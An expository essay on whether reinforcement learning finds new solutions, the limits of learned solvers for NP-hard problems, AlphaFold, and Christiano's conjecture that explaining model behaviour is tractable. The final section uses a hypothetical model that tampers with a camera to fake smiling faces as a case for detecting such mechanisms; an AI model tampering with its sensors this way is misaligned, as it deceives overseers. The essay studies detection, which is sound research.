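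In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Gradient descent then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

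If all eight answers are wrong, every adjusted score is 0 and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes training least effective on the problems the model would learn the most from.

### How rare is too rare

If each sample is correct with probability p, then N independent samples include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose a developer draws 64 samples on each of 10,000 problems, or 640,000 samples in total:

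| Chance that a sample is correct | Chance of a success in 64 samples | Correct answers expected in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 6,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 64 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 0.64 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000064% | 0.00000064 |

If one answer in 10,000 is correct, training has about 64 correct answers to reinforce. If only one in a trillion is correct, the developer would have to repeat the training about 1.6 million times to expect a single correct answer. For a network with 100 billion weights, generating a trillion answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about a fifth of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

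Such tiny probabilities arise easily in long solutions. If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets all 40 right about once in a trillion attempts. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this effect to explain how reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, arguing that practice on problems the model can already solve makes individual steps more reliable, which allows it to solve longer problems.

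Rewarding individual steps helps even more. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps with four options at each, and only one sequence is correct. A random attempt has about a one in a trillion chance of success. But if the checker identifies the first wrong step, the learner needs at most four tries per step, or 80 in all. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves an exponential reduction of this kind for a simple tree of possible solutions.

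Learning without such help also has a theoretical limit. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that any algorithm that interacts with a language model by sampling from it has a minimum running time set by how well the starting model covers good answers, even though learning from little data does not require good coverage. Parity has a similar gap between the data and the computation that learning requires.

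### The case that training only sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or only makes a model better at producing solutions it already had. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they draw at least k samples, calculate the chance that k of them picked at random would all be wrong, and subtract that from 1.

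Pass@1 is a model's average accuracy on a single attempt, while pass@256 is the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Training can raise the first and lower the second. A model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, both figures become 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

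| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but after training the model could solve about 58 fewer of them in 256 attempts. In a separate test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had not, but failed to solve four that the starting model had.

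A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. They looked at the GSM8K school math problems that the starting model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. They also found that the starting model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

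Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model did better than its starting model at every k. Yue and colleagues suggest that most answers far from what a language model has already learned are nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps returning the model to familiar solutions.

However, pass@256 is very sensitive to small changes in low success rates. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, its accuracy drops by less than one percentage point, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success from 2.5% to 92%. The increase looks like a new ability, although the starting model would have solved the problem about once in 10,000 attempts.

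The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. An answer is new in a useful sense if nobody could realistically have obtained it by sampling the starting model.

### Longer training and the DELTA puzzles

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can go beyond the starting model if it continues long enough. Their evidence came from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, on which the starting model did poorly, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues caution that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

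Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test called DELTA, which consists of families of similar programming problems. One set is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry coloured tapes. The model has to write a program that accepts some tapes and rejects others. The program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on which colour it was, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions before.

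In the main family of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. If its chance of success was the same on every problem, that chance was probably no higher than about 0.02% per attempt.

Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Finally, they took a model trained with partial credit and again rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the model solved the whole test set.

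Each training step used 48 problems with 16 programs for each, or 768 programs. If one program in 10,000 was correct, a success would appear about every 13 steps. Each success makes similar programs more likely, which leads to more successes. This helps explain why progress was very slow at first and then accelerated. Partial credit only had to make correct programs common enough for the model to learn the rest from the ordinary reward.

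This did not work for every family. In a harder one, the model earned slightly more partial credit but never produced a correct program. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely related to the target. Pattern-recognition puzzles prepared the model well, but number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had learned separately, such as handling gravity and a moving container, compared with almost none before. It still failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where training improved the skills it targeted but left accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

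DELTA is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only sharpen what a model already does within a realistic number of attempts. However, its test cases gave the model information about how close each program was to being correct. Partial credit of this kind requires partly correct solutions to score better than wrong ones, which is not the case for parity functions.

### Hints and borrowed solutions

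In practice, models often fail every attempt at a problem. *POPE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a mathematics training set, when given 32 attempts at each. The paper's remedy is to show the model the beginning of a known solution and let it continue. In the 40-step example, where each step has a 50% chance of being correct, supplying the first 27 steps would raise the chance of finishing correctly from about one in a trillion to one in 8,192.

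Another approach uses a language model to judge partial progress. In *ExpRL* (2026), the judge compares each attempt with a reference solution that is never included in the prompt of the model being trained. Training with these scores prepared models for later training with all-or-nothing rewards better than training them directly on written solutions did.

Cai and colleagues measured which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 for five models was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is large for about 60 worked solutions per model, but some of the new reasoning came from the teacher rather than from reinforcement learning.

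### Newer evidence on both sides

Several later studies suggest that a model can gain and lose abilities in the same training run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked individual mathematics problems during training. Some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 fell.

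They blame continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and this reflects its true success rate, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. More practice can't improve pass@256 on that problem, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiments, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two collections of hard problems from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

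Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts were wrong, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but their method gives every wrong answer a score of −1 and makes it less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. This can help if a correct answer is already among the more likely alternatives, but it probably won't help much if the correct answer has a probability of one in a trillion.

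Chen and colleagues' final method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On three larger collections, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points. Sampling noise makes individual cases hard to interpret, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The experiments used models of about seven billion weights and a single training set, so the results may not hold for larger models.

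Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest why earlier studies disagreed. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, showing them some digits much more often than others, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Extra practice on the rare digits at first increased the number of images a network could classify within several attempts. With longer training, the network forgot the common digits and the number fell. Networks that started reinforcement learning from random weights did not show this decline.

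They also found that reinforcement learning changes language models so little that a linear approximation around the starting weights often predicts the trained model's behaviour well. They propose that a model has little to forget on unfamiliar puzzles, so its new abilities show up in pass@k. In mathematics, where the starting model is already good, forgetting can hide the gains. This would reconcile ProRL and DELTA with the results of Yue and colleagues.

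The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the skills a model starts with. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills when the model already had the component skills. When it lacked them, the starting model matched the trained one within 32 attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 3 × 7 + 8 = 29). Trained models could reuse smaller calculations in longer problems and in arrangements they had not practised.

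Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, defend the older view. In their experiment, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, which performed about equally well throughout the model's training. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge and only learned to use it better. But supporters of the opposite view would expect pass@256 to rise, and the classifiers' steady performance does not rule out that the model learned new ways of solving problems.

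The newer evidence therefore weakens the claim that reinforcement learning can never extend the range of problems a model solves, but it supports the narrower finding that the usual method often fails to do so. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to preserve the model's ability to solve problems that it solved only occasionally before this training. It adds that solving problems beyond those still requires help, such as a teacher, easier problems, rewards for steps, tools or search.

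### AlphaZero and learning from search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, shows how far training can go when search supplies better answers. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game and a network with random weights, but no human games.

AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that lead to promising positions and that it has not explored often. It then calculates new probabilities from the number of simulations that passed through each move, so they take into account the positions reached further ahead.

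Training then moves the network's own judgement towards the result of the search. For each position, it reduces

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The search gives move i probability πᵢ, and the network gives it pᵢ. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 2%, but the search gives it 60%. Training raises the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search focuses on stronger moves from the start and can find something the previous one missed.

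AlphaZero also avoids the problem of rare rewards by playing against itself. A program that moved at random would almost never beat a champion, but when it plays a copy of itself, one side wins every game that isn't a draw. The opponent gets stronger as the program improves.

In quick test games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times at one minute per move, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. Training used about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats, while *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. AlphaZero therefore had to learn patterns that apply to positions it had never seen.

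The match results measure the network and the search together, so they do not show how well the network would play alone. But the network clearly contained a lot of useful knowledge, because AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero also rediscovered the most common human openings during training.

Yue and colleagues warn against assuming that language models will improve in the same way. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and may write thousands of tokens. It therefore needs earlier training on text to produce anything worth rewarding, and that training also limits what it tries. Mathematics also has no evenly matched opponent, so someone has to find problems of the right difficulty.

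### Solutions that training reaches in stages

A trained model can rely on a solution that its starting version had almost no chance of producing. Suppose a strategy requires four discoveries, each with a one-in-1,000 chance once the earlier ones are in place. Finding all four in one attempt would take about a trillion samples. If each discovery earns a reward and training makes it reliable before the search for the next one begins, finding all four takes about 4,000 samples, plus the training needed to reinforce each discovery.

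The training run could find the whole strategy even though no single step could, which is consistent with the elementary bound. DELTA is a small example with language models, and AlphaZero is a much larger one. Nobody had to know AlphaZero's strategy beforehand, because the rules of the game were enough to score each attempt.

The saving disappears if the model gets no reward until it has made all four discoveries. The search then takes about a trillion samples again, no matter how training divides it into steps. Recovering a secure cipher's key poses the same difficulty, which reinforcement learning can't avoid unless the reward or the data reveals something about the key.

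## Learned solvers for NP-hard problems

Most of the searches described so far take place during training, but a model may also have to search every time it runs. A network that plans delivery routes gets a new map with each request, and finding the shortest route is NP-hard. A developer could train such a network once, using an enormous amount of compute, and then run it on millions of maps. This would be very valuable if the trained network could give fast, exact answers to problems that have no efficient general algorithm.

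### Why expensive training does not remove the barrier

Trained weights are a form of advice in the complexity-theory sense. If a network's size and running time are polynomial in the length of its input, a polynomial-size Boolean circuit can do the same computation. Theorems about such circuits therefore apply to the network even if its developer had unlimited compute for training.

By the Karp–Lipton theorem, which Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 and Michael Sipser strengthened, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level if satisfiability has polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". Satisfiability is on the first level because it asks only whether there is an assignment that makes a formula true. The second level includes the question of whether there is a Boolean circuit with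 at most k gates that matches a given circuit for every input. Each further level adds one more switch. Most theorists believe that every level contains questions that the levels below cannot express. If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, every question with more switches could be rewritten with only one.

The proof moves "there is" ahead of "for every" in a question. Take a question of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes a certain quick test?" Each x might need a different y, with no pattern. But if a small Boolean circuit solves satisfiability, another small circuit can find a suitable y for any x that has one by fixing its bits one at a time. The question can then be rewritten as "is there a small Boolean circuit that, for every x, outputs a y that passes the test?" The answer stays the same, because if some x has no suitable y, no circuit can output one. Repeating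 this step shortens any longer chain of "for every" and "is there" to two parts.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no weights of size polynomial in the instance size can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly. More training can't help, because no such weights exist. This differs from a pseudorandom function, which has good weights that training cannot find. Letting the model write out polynomially many intermediate steps when it runs doesn't help either, because a larger Boolean circuit, still of polynomial size, could carry out all the steps.

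The theorem does not rule out useful solvers. A network could still solve most instances, solve all instances up to some practical size, or find routes that are nearly the shortest.

### Labelled examples cover only part of the problem

Training a solver requires labelled examples, which are themselves difficult to produce. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that any efficient generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier subproblem. Their proof assumes that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists believe this assumption, which implies that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

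Suppose a randomized polynomial-time program generates formulas and correctly labels each one "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Anyone who knows the program's random choices can rerun it and confirm that it outputs the same formula and label, so those choices are a short proof that the label is right. The program can therefore never produce an unsatisfiable formula that has no short proof, however many examples it generates.

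"Easier" here means only that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, which is also true of factoring when the question is whether a number has a factor below some limit. A generator that starts from random primes can label their products with little computation, but a solver that sees only the products would have to factor them. The theorem shows that efficiently generated data leaves something out, but the examples in that data may still be hard.

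The theorem does not apply when developers label examples with a slow, exact solver. They can label only a limited number this way, so they often make more by altering the labelled examples in ways that don't change the answer. Yehuda and colleagues tested this approach on the database problem of deciding whether every result of one query must also be a result of another. (For example, everyone who bought a book and a film also bought a book.) They sampled pairs of queries from the region where the usual answer changes from "yes" to "no", labelled them with a theorem prover called Vampire, and added altered copies.

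Their network reached 94.2% accuracy on test examples made in the same way. It scored 80.4% on a set of all pairs of small queries. On pairs of larger queries, split equally between "yes" and "no" answers so that guessing would score 50%, it scored 64.7%, an error rate about six times that of the first test. The test sets also differ in query size, so altered copies may not account for the whole drop. Still, a developer who had run only the first test would have badly overestimated the network's accuracy.

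### Satisfiability

Networks can also train without labels by using the number of a formula's conditions that an assignment violates as the error, since this number is easy to compute. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues trained a network called NeuroSAT with and without labels in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026). It found satisfying assignments much more often when it trained without labels.

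NeuroSAT is a graph neural network that repeatedly passes messages between a formula's variables and the conditions that contain them. Skenderi and colleagues compared it and a similar network, QuerySAT, with conventional methods on random formulas. Each condition involves three variables in 3-SAT and four in 4-SAT. Large random 3-SAT formulas almost always have a solution below 4.267 conditions per variable and almost never have one above that ratio. For 4-SAT the threshold is 9.931.

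The table gives the share of formulas with up to 256 variables that each method solved, out of those that at least one method solved. The last two columns give estimates of the highest number of conditions per variable at which each method still works on very large formulas.

| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.48% | 47.52% | 3.8 | at most 8.1 |
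| QuerySAT | 92.38% | 66.57% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75% | 82.61% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.15% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The best method, Focused Metropolis Search, involves no training. It picks a violated condition, considers changing one of its variables, and sometimes accepts a change that violates more conditions so that it doesn't get stuck. It can solve large 4-SAT formulas with between about 9.1 and 9.8 conditions per variable, which neither network can. Between 9.8 and 9.931, solutions almost always exist, but none of the methods tested can be relied on to find one.

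The networks were trained on formulas with at most 256 variables, which may partly explain their poor results on larger ones but can't explain their low scores on 4-SAT formulas of the sizes they trained on. More computation at run time helped NeuroSAT, which solved far more 3-SAT formulas when the number of rounds of messages grew with the size of the formula than when it stopped after 32 rounds. Many studies of learned solvers use only 3-SAT, where the difference between networks and conventional methods is smallest.

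### Independent sets

An independent set is a group of nodes in a network with no link between any two of them, such as a group of party guests of whom no two have quarrelled. Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) compared four learned methods with ReduMIS, a leading conventional solver, and with a simple greedy rule that repeatedly picks the node with the fewest links, then deletes it and its neighbours from the network.

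The learned methods had up to 96 hours on powerful GPUs, including training, and normally trained on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs. ReduMIS had one processor thread and at most 24 hours. The table gives the average size of the sets they found in random graphs:

| Nodes | Average links per node | Greedy rule | Best learned method | ReduMIS | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
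| 100 | 10 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 311.7 | 316.1 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 4.1% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 80.8 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 613.8 | no result | 670.9 | – |

ReduMIS doesn't prove that its sets are the largest possible, so the true gaps may be bigger. None of the learned methods could train on graphs with 10,000 nodes within the limits, while ReduMIS can handle graphs with a million. iSCO, a sampling method that runs on GPUs without any learning, came close to ReduMIS on many of the graphs it could fit into memory. On collections of real social networks, nearly all the methods, including the greedy rule, did equally well, probably because those graphs are easy.

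Wu and colleagues also examined how the learned methods choose nodes. One of them, LTFT, adds nodes one at a time with a neural network and never removes one. On nearly all random graphs with an average of at least 30 links per node, it picked a node with the fewest remaining links more than 85% of the time, so it had mostly learned the greedy rule. When the choices of ReduMIS and the other strongest methods were put in a comparable order, they departed from that rule mainly in the first third and largely followed it afterwards. ReduMIS can also undo an early choice that turns out badly.

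Random graphs also show that a theoretical limit may have little bearing on problems of practical size. For n nodes with an average of d links, the largest independent set approaches 2n ln d / d nodes as n and d grow. No known polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find noticeably more than half of that, and Amin Coja-Oghlan and Charilaos Efthymiou conjectured that none exists. With 3,000 nodes and 100 links each, half is about 138, yet ReduMIS found sets of about 201 nodes and the greedy rule about 184. The conjecture concerns extremely large graphs, so these results don't refute it. One of the related proofs assumes more than e²⁰ links per node, or about 485 million.

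### Routes

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 machine-learning solvers on this and seven other problems, allowing an hour for each instance. It measured each answer's gap to the best known one, from 0 to 100%. A tour twice as long as the best known has a gap of 50%, and a solver that returns no valid answer gets 100%.

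The easier set of maps had between 1,002 and 18,512 cities. Researchers already know the shortest tour for every one of them, so NP-hardness has not prevented exact solutions to fairly large instances. A conventional program called LKH-3 had an average gap of 0.03%, and the best neural solver had 2.51%. Other results included:

| Problem | Size | Conventional solver | Best neural solver | Best program written by a language model |
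|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes, easier set | 200–483 stops | 0.11% | 1.97% | 3.86% |
| Delivery routes, harder set | 3,000–30,000 stops | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Travelling salesman, harder set | 10,000–10 million cities | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Independent set, harder set | 1,150–4,000 nodes | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |

Neural solvers had looked much better in earlier tests. LEHD, for example, had a reported gap of 0.72% on a standard collection of maps. Its gap was 10.23% on the easier maps of Feng and colleagues and 76.84% on the harder ones. The 76.84% figure includes maps for which it returned no tour. LEHD adds one city at a time, so a map with 10 million cities would need 10 million passes through its network.

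Learning improved weak conventional methods. A simple procedure that repeatedly replaces two links of a tour with shorter ones had a gap of 20.09% on the easier maps, and adding the neural network DIFUSCO reduced it to 4.19%. Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether neural networks could improve the strongest solvers in the same way.

How well a network learns also depends on the kind of instance. Feng and colleagues trained networks to help connect given points with the lowest total weight of links, a task that may require extra junctions. When the weights were ordinary distances on a flat map, the network soon learned to predict where the junctions should go. A similar network made no progress when the weights did not come from distances on a map. The researchers conclude that these networks rely on local patterns, which are abundant in flat maps.

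*Aligning LLMs with Graph Neural Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports more favourable results for a newer solver, AlignOpt, which found the best tour on 14 of 24 maps with 1,000 to 18,512 cities. OR-Tools, a general-purpose optimisation package, was best on six, and the rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city was best on one. Both are much weaker than LKH-3, so the result does not show that learned solvers have caught up with the best conventional ones.

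In the last column of the table, the language model writes a program to solve the problem, tests it on practice instances, and revises it over 64 rounds. The finished program then runs without the model. On the harder delivery routes, one such program beat HGS, the conventional solver, by 0.22 percentage points, but there were only ten instances and the difference is small compared with the variation between them. The programs mostly combined well-known search methods, and Feng and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm. They used o4-mini, a model from 2025, so stronger models may write better programs.

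Neither these programs nor the neural solvers show signs of relying on something intractable to find.

### Protein structure

Predicting the shape of a protein looks like a counterexample, because a neural network does it well even though the problem is NP-hard in simplified models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the simplest models, each amino acid either repels water (H) or does not (P), and the chain runs between neighbouring points of a grid without crossing itself. The best fold has the most pairs of H amino acids that are next to each other on the grid but not along the chain. For example, the chain HPPH can bend into a square that brings its two ends together, which gives one such pair. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁶⁰ possible folds on a three-dimensional grid. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the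 best one is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid.

AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from experimentally determined protein structures. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted the positions of protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångström.

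The standard explanation is that natural proteins are atypical sequences. Many fold within seconds, even though the cell has no special means of solving NP-hard problems. A protein that often got stuck in the wrong shape would be useless or harmful, so evolution tended to keep sequences that fold reliably. In 1987, Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes described such proteins as "minimally frustrated", meaning that few of their internal forces pull towards conflicting shapes. A partly folded chain can then improve step by step, much as gradient descent can when small improvements lead towards a good solution. AlphaFold only has to predict the shapes that such chains actually take, not find the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain.

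AlphaFold also uses evolutionary evidence when it runs, by comparing a protein with related sequences from other organisms. If two distant positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold's developers found that accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov showed that AlphaFold could judge the quality of proposed structures well without this information. They argued that it has learned roughly which shapes are stable, but uses the related sequences to find them. If so, AlphaFold depends on evolutionary evidence for the hardest part of the search.

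Proteins without close relatives are therefore a better test of what AlphaFold can do alone. It often predicts the structures of artificial proteins from a single sequence. But their designers usually choose sequences that should fold reliably, so these may be easy instances too. AlphaFold does worse on proteins that switch between two folds. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found in 2022 that 94% of its predictions for such proteins matched one of the known folds but not the other.

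The sequences in Berger and Leighton's proof, which encode a packing puzzle, would be much harder. A real chain with a comparable sequence might itself get stuck before reaching its lowest-energy shape, so there might be no single structure for AlphaFold to predict.

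## Whether an observer can find what training found

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual analysis to explain how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. For larger models, an observer would need an automatic method, and it is not obvious that an efficient one exists.

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, conjectured that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more computation than finding and running the model. If true, this would extend the elementary bound from weights to explanations, and an observer with resources similar to those used in training could explain whatever training found.

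An explanation in this sense may be as long as the model and impossible for a person to read, but it has to be specific. If a model often predicts that a camera will show a smiling face, for example, the explanation must distinguish cases where the prediction is based on a person being in front of the camera from cases where it is based on someone tampering with the camera.

### Searching for the explanation during training

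Christiano assumes that researchers will eventually have a formal definition of an explanation and an efficient way to check one. Finding an explanation then becomes, like training, a search with a score that a computer can calculate. His argument that this search is tractable begins with the size of the explanation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and one might hope to explain a simple behaviour, such as the tendency of "happy" and "smile" to occur together, with at most that many numbers.

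If a model of k bits has an explanation of at most k bits, an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model, because there are about 2ᵏ candidates for each. Local search, which tries small random changes and keeps those that lower the error, needs the stronger assumption that a good explanation of the current model can be updated to explain the next version with a change no larger than the change to the model. The observer can then update the explanation after every step of training. Christiano finds gradient descent more complicated to analyse, but thinks an argument for local search would very plausibly extend to it.

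That extension is a weak point, because something with a short description can still be hard for gradient descent to find, as parity functions show. An explanation could likewise be shorter than the model but much harder to find, if partly correct explanations scored no better than wrong ones.

### Gliders

Christiano also gives an example in which the explanation is longer than the model. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a regularity in a large simulation might depend on how one particular pattern of 250 cells behaves, and describing that pattern takes more bits than the rules do.

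His answer uses gliders, patterns of five live cells that move diagonally across the grid. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* introduced them as a simple case of finding hidden structure by looking for what explains a correlation. Suppose one arrangement of live cells often precedes another because a passing glider causes both. Gliders can produce a strong correlation only if they appear often, and then a search through random cells will also find them. An observer who uses as much computation for this search as the model uses to simulate the cells should find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them.

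Rough numbers show why this is reasonable. A glider fits in a three-by-three square and has 16 forms. If every cell starts alive or dead with equal probability, about one position in two million holds a glider surrounded by a ring of dead cells, so a 10,000-by-10,000 grid would start with nearly 50 of them. A particular pattern of 250 cells would occur at about one position in 10⁷⁵, which is too rare to find by random search but also too rare to affect the results. If someone had deliberately placed the pattern in the starting grid, a full description of the model would include it, so the explanation would not have to be longer than the model.

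The example replaces the claim that explanations are smaller than models with a looser one, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. Christiano says his discussion leaves out many complexities, including that a search may turn up a pattern without showing that it is the reason for anything. He had neither a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case nor a clear counterexample.

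### Telling two mechanisms apart

Telling apart two mechanisms that produce a behaviour doesn't require explaining the behaviour. An observer only needs an efficient test that identifies which mechanism was responsible in a particular case. Christiano calls the claim that such tests can always be found "tractability of discrimination".

Christiano considers the conjecture about discrimination the more basic of his two. If no efficient test could distinguish a real face from a tampered camera, a developer could not train a model to report the difference, even with perfect labels. He says that in a deep sense such a model would not "know" that it was tampering with the camera. He also thinks an argument for discrimination would probably suggest a similar one for explanation.

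Determinants provide an example with a known test, which Christiano credits to Dan Kane. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. It can be 0 because a row is all zeros, as in the table with rows 3, 5 and 0, 0. It can also be 0 because the two products happen to cancel, as in the table with rows 1, 2 and 2, 4, where 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. Replacing every nonzero entry with a random number and recalculating shows which mechanism is responsible. The first table's determinant is still 0, while the second's almost certainly is not. The same test works on large tables, where a pattern of zeros that forces the determinant to be 0 can be much harder to see.

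### The Fermat primality test

Christiano's hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, if n is prime and does not divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 7 and a = 2, this gives 2⁶ = 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁴ leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 cannot be prime. The test tries one or more random values of a, called bases, and accepts n as prime if the remainder is always 1.

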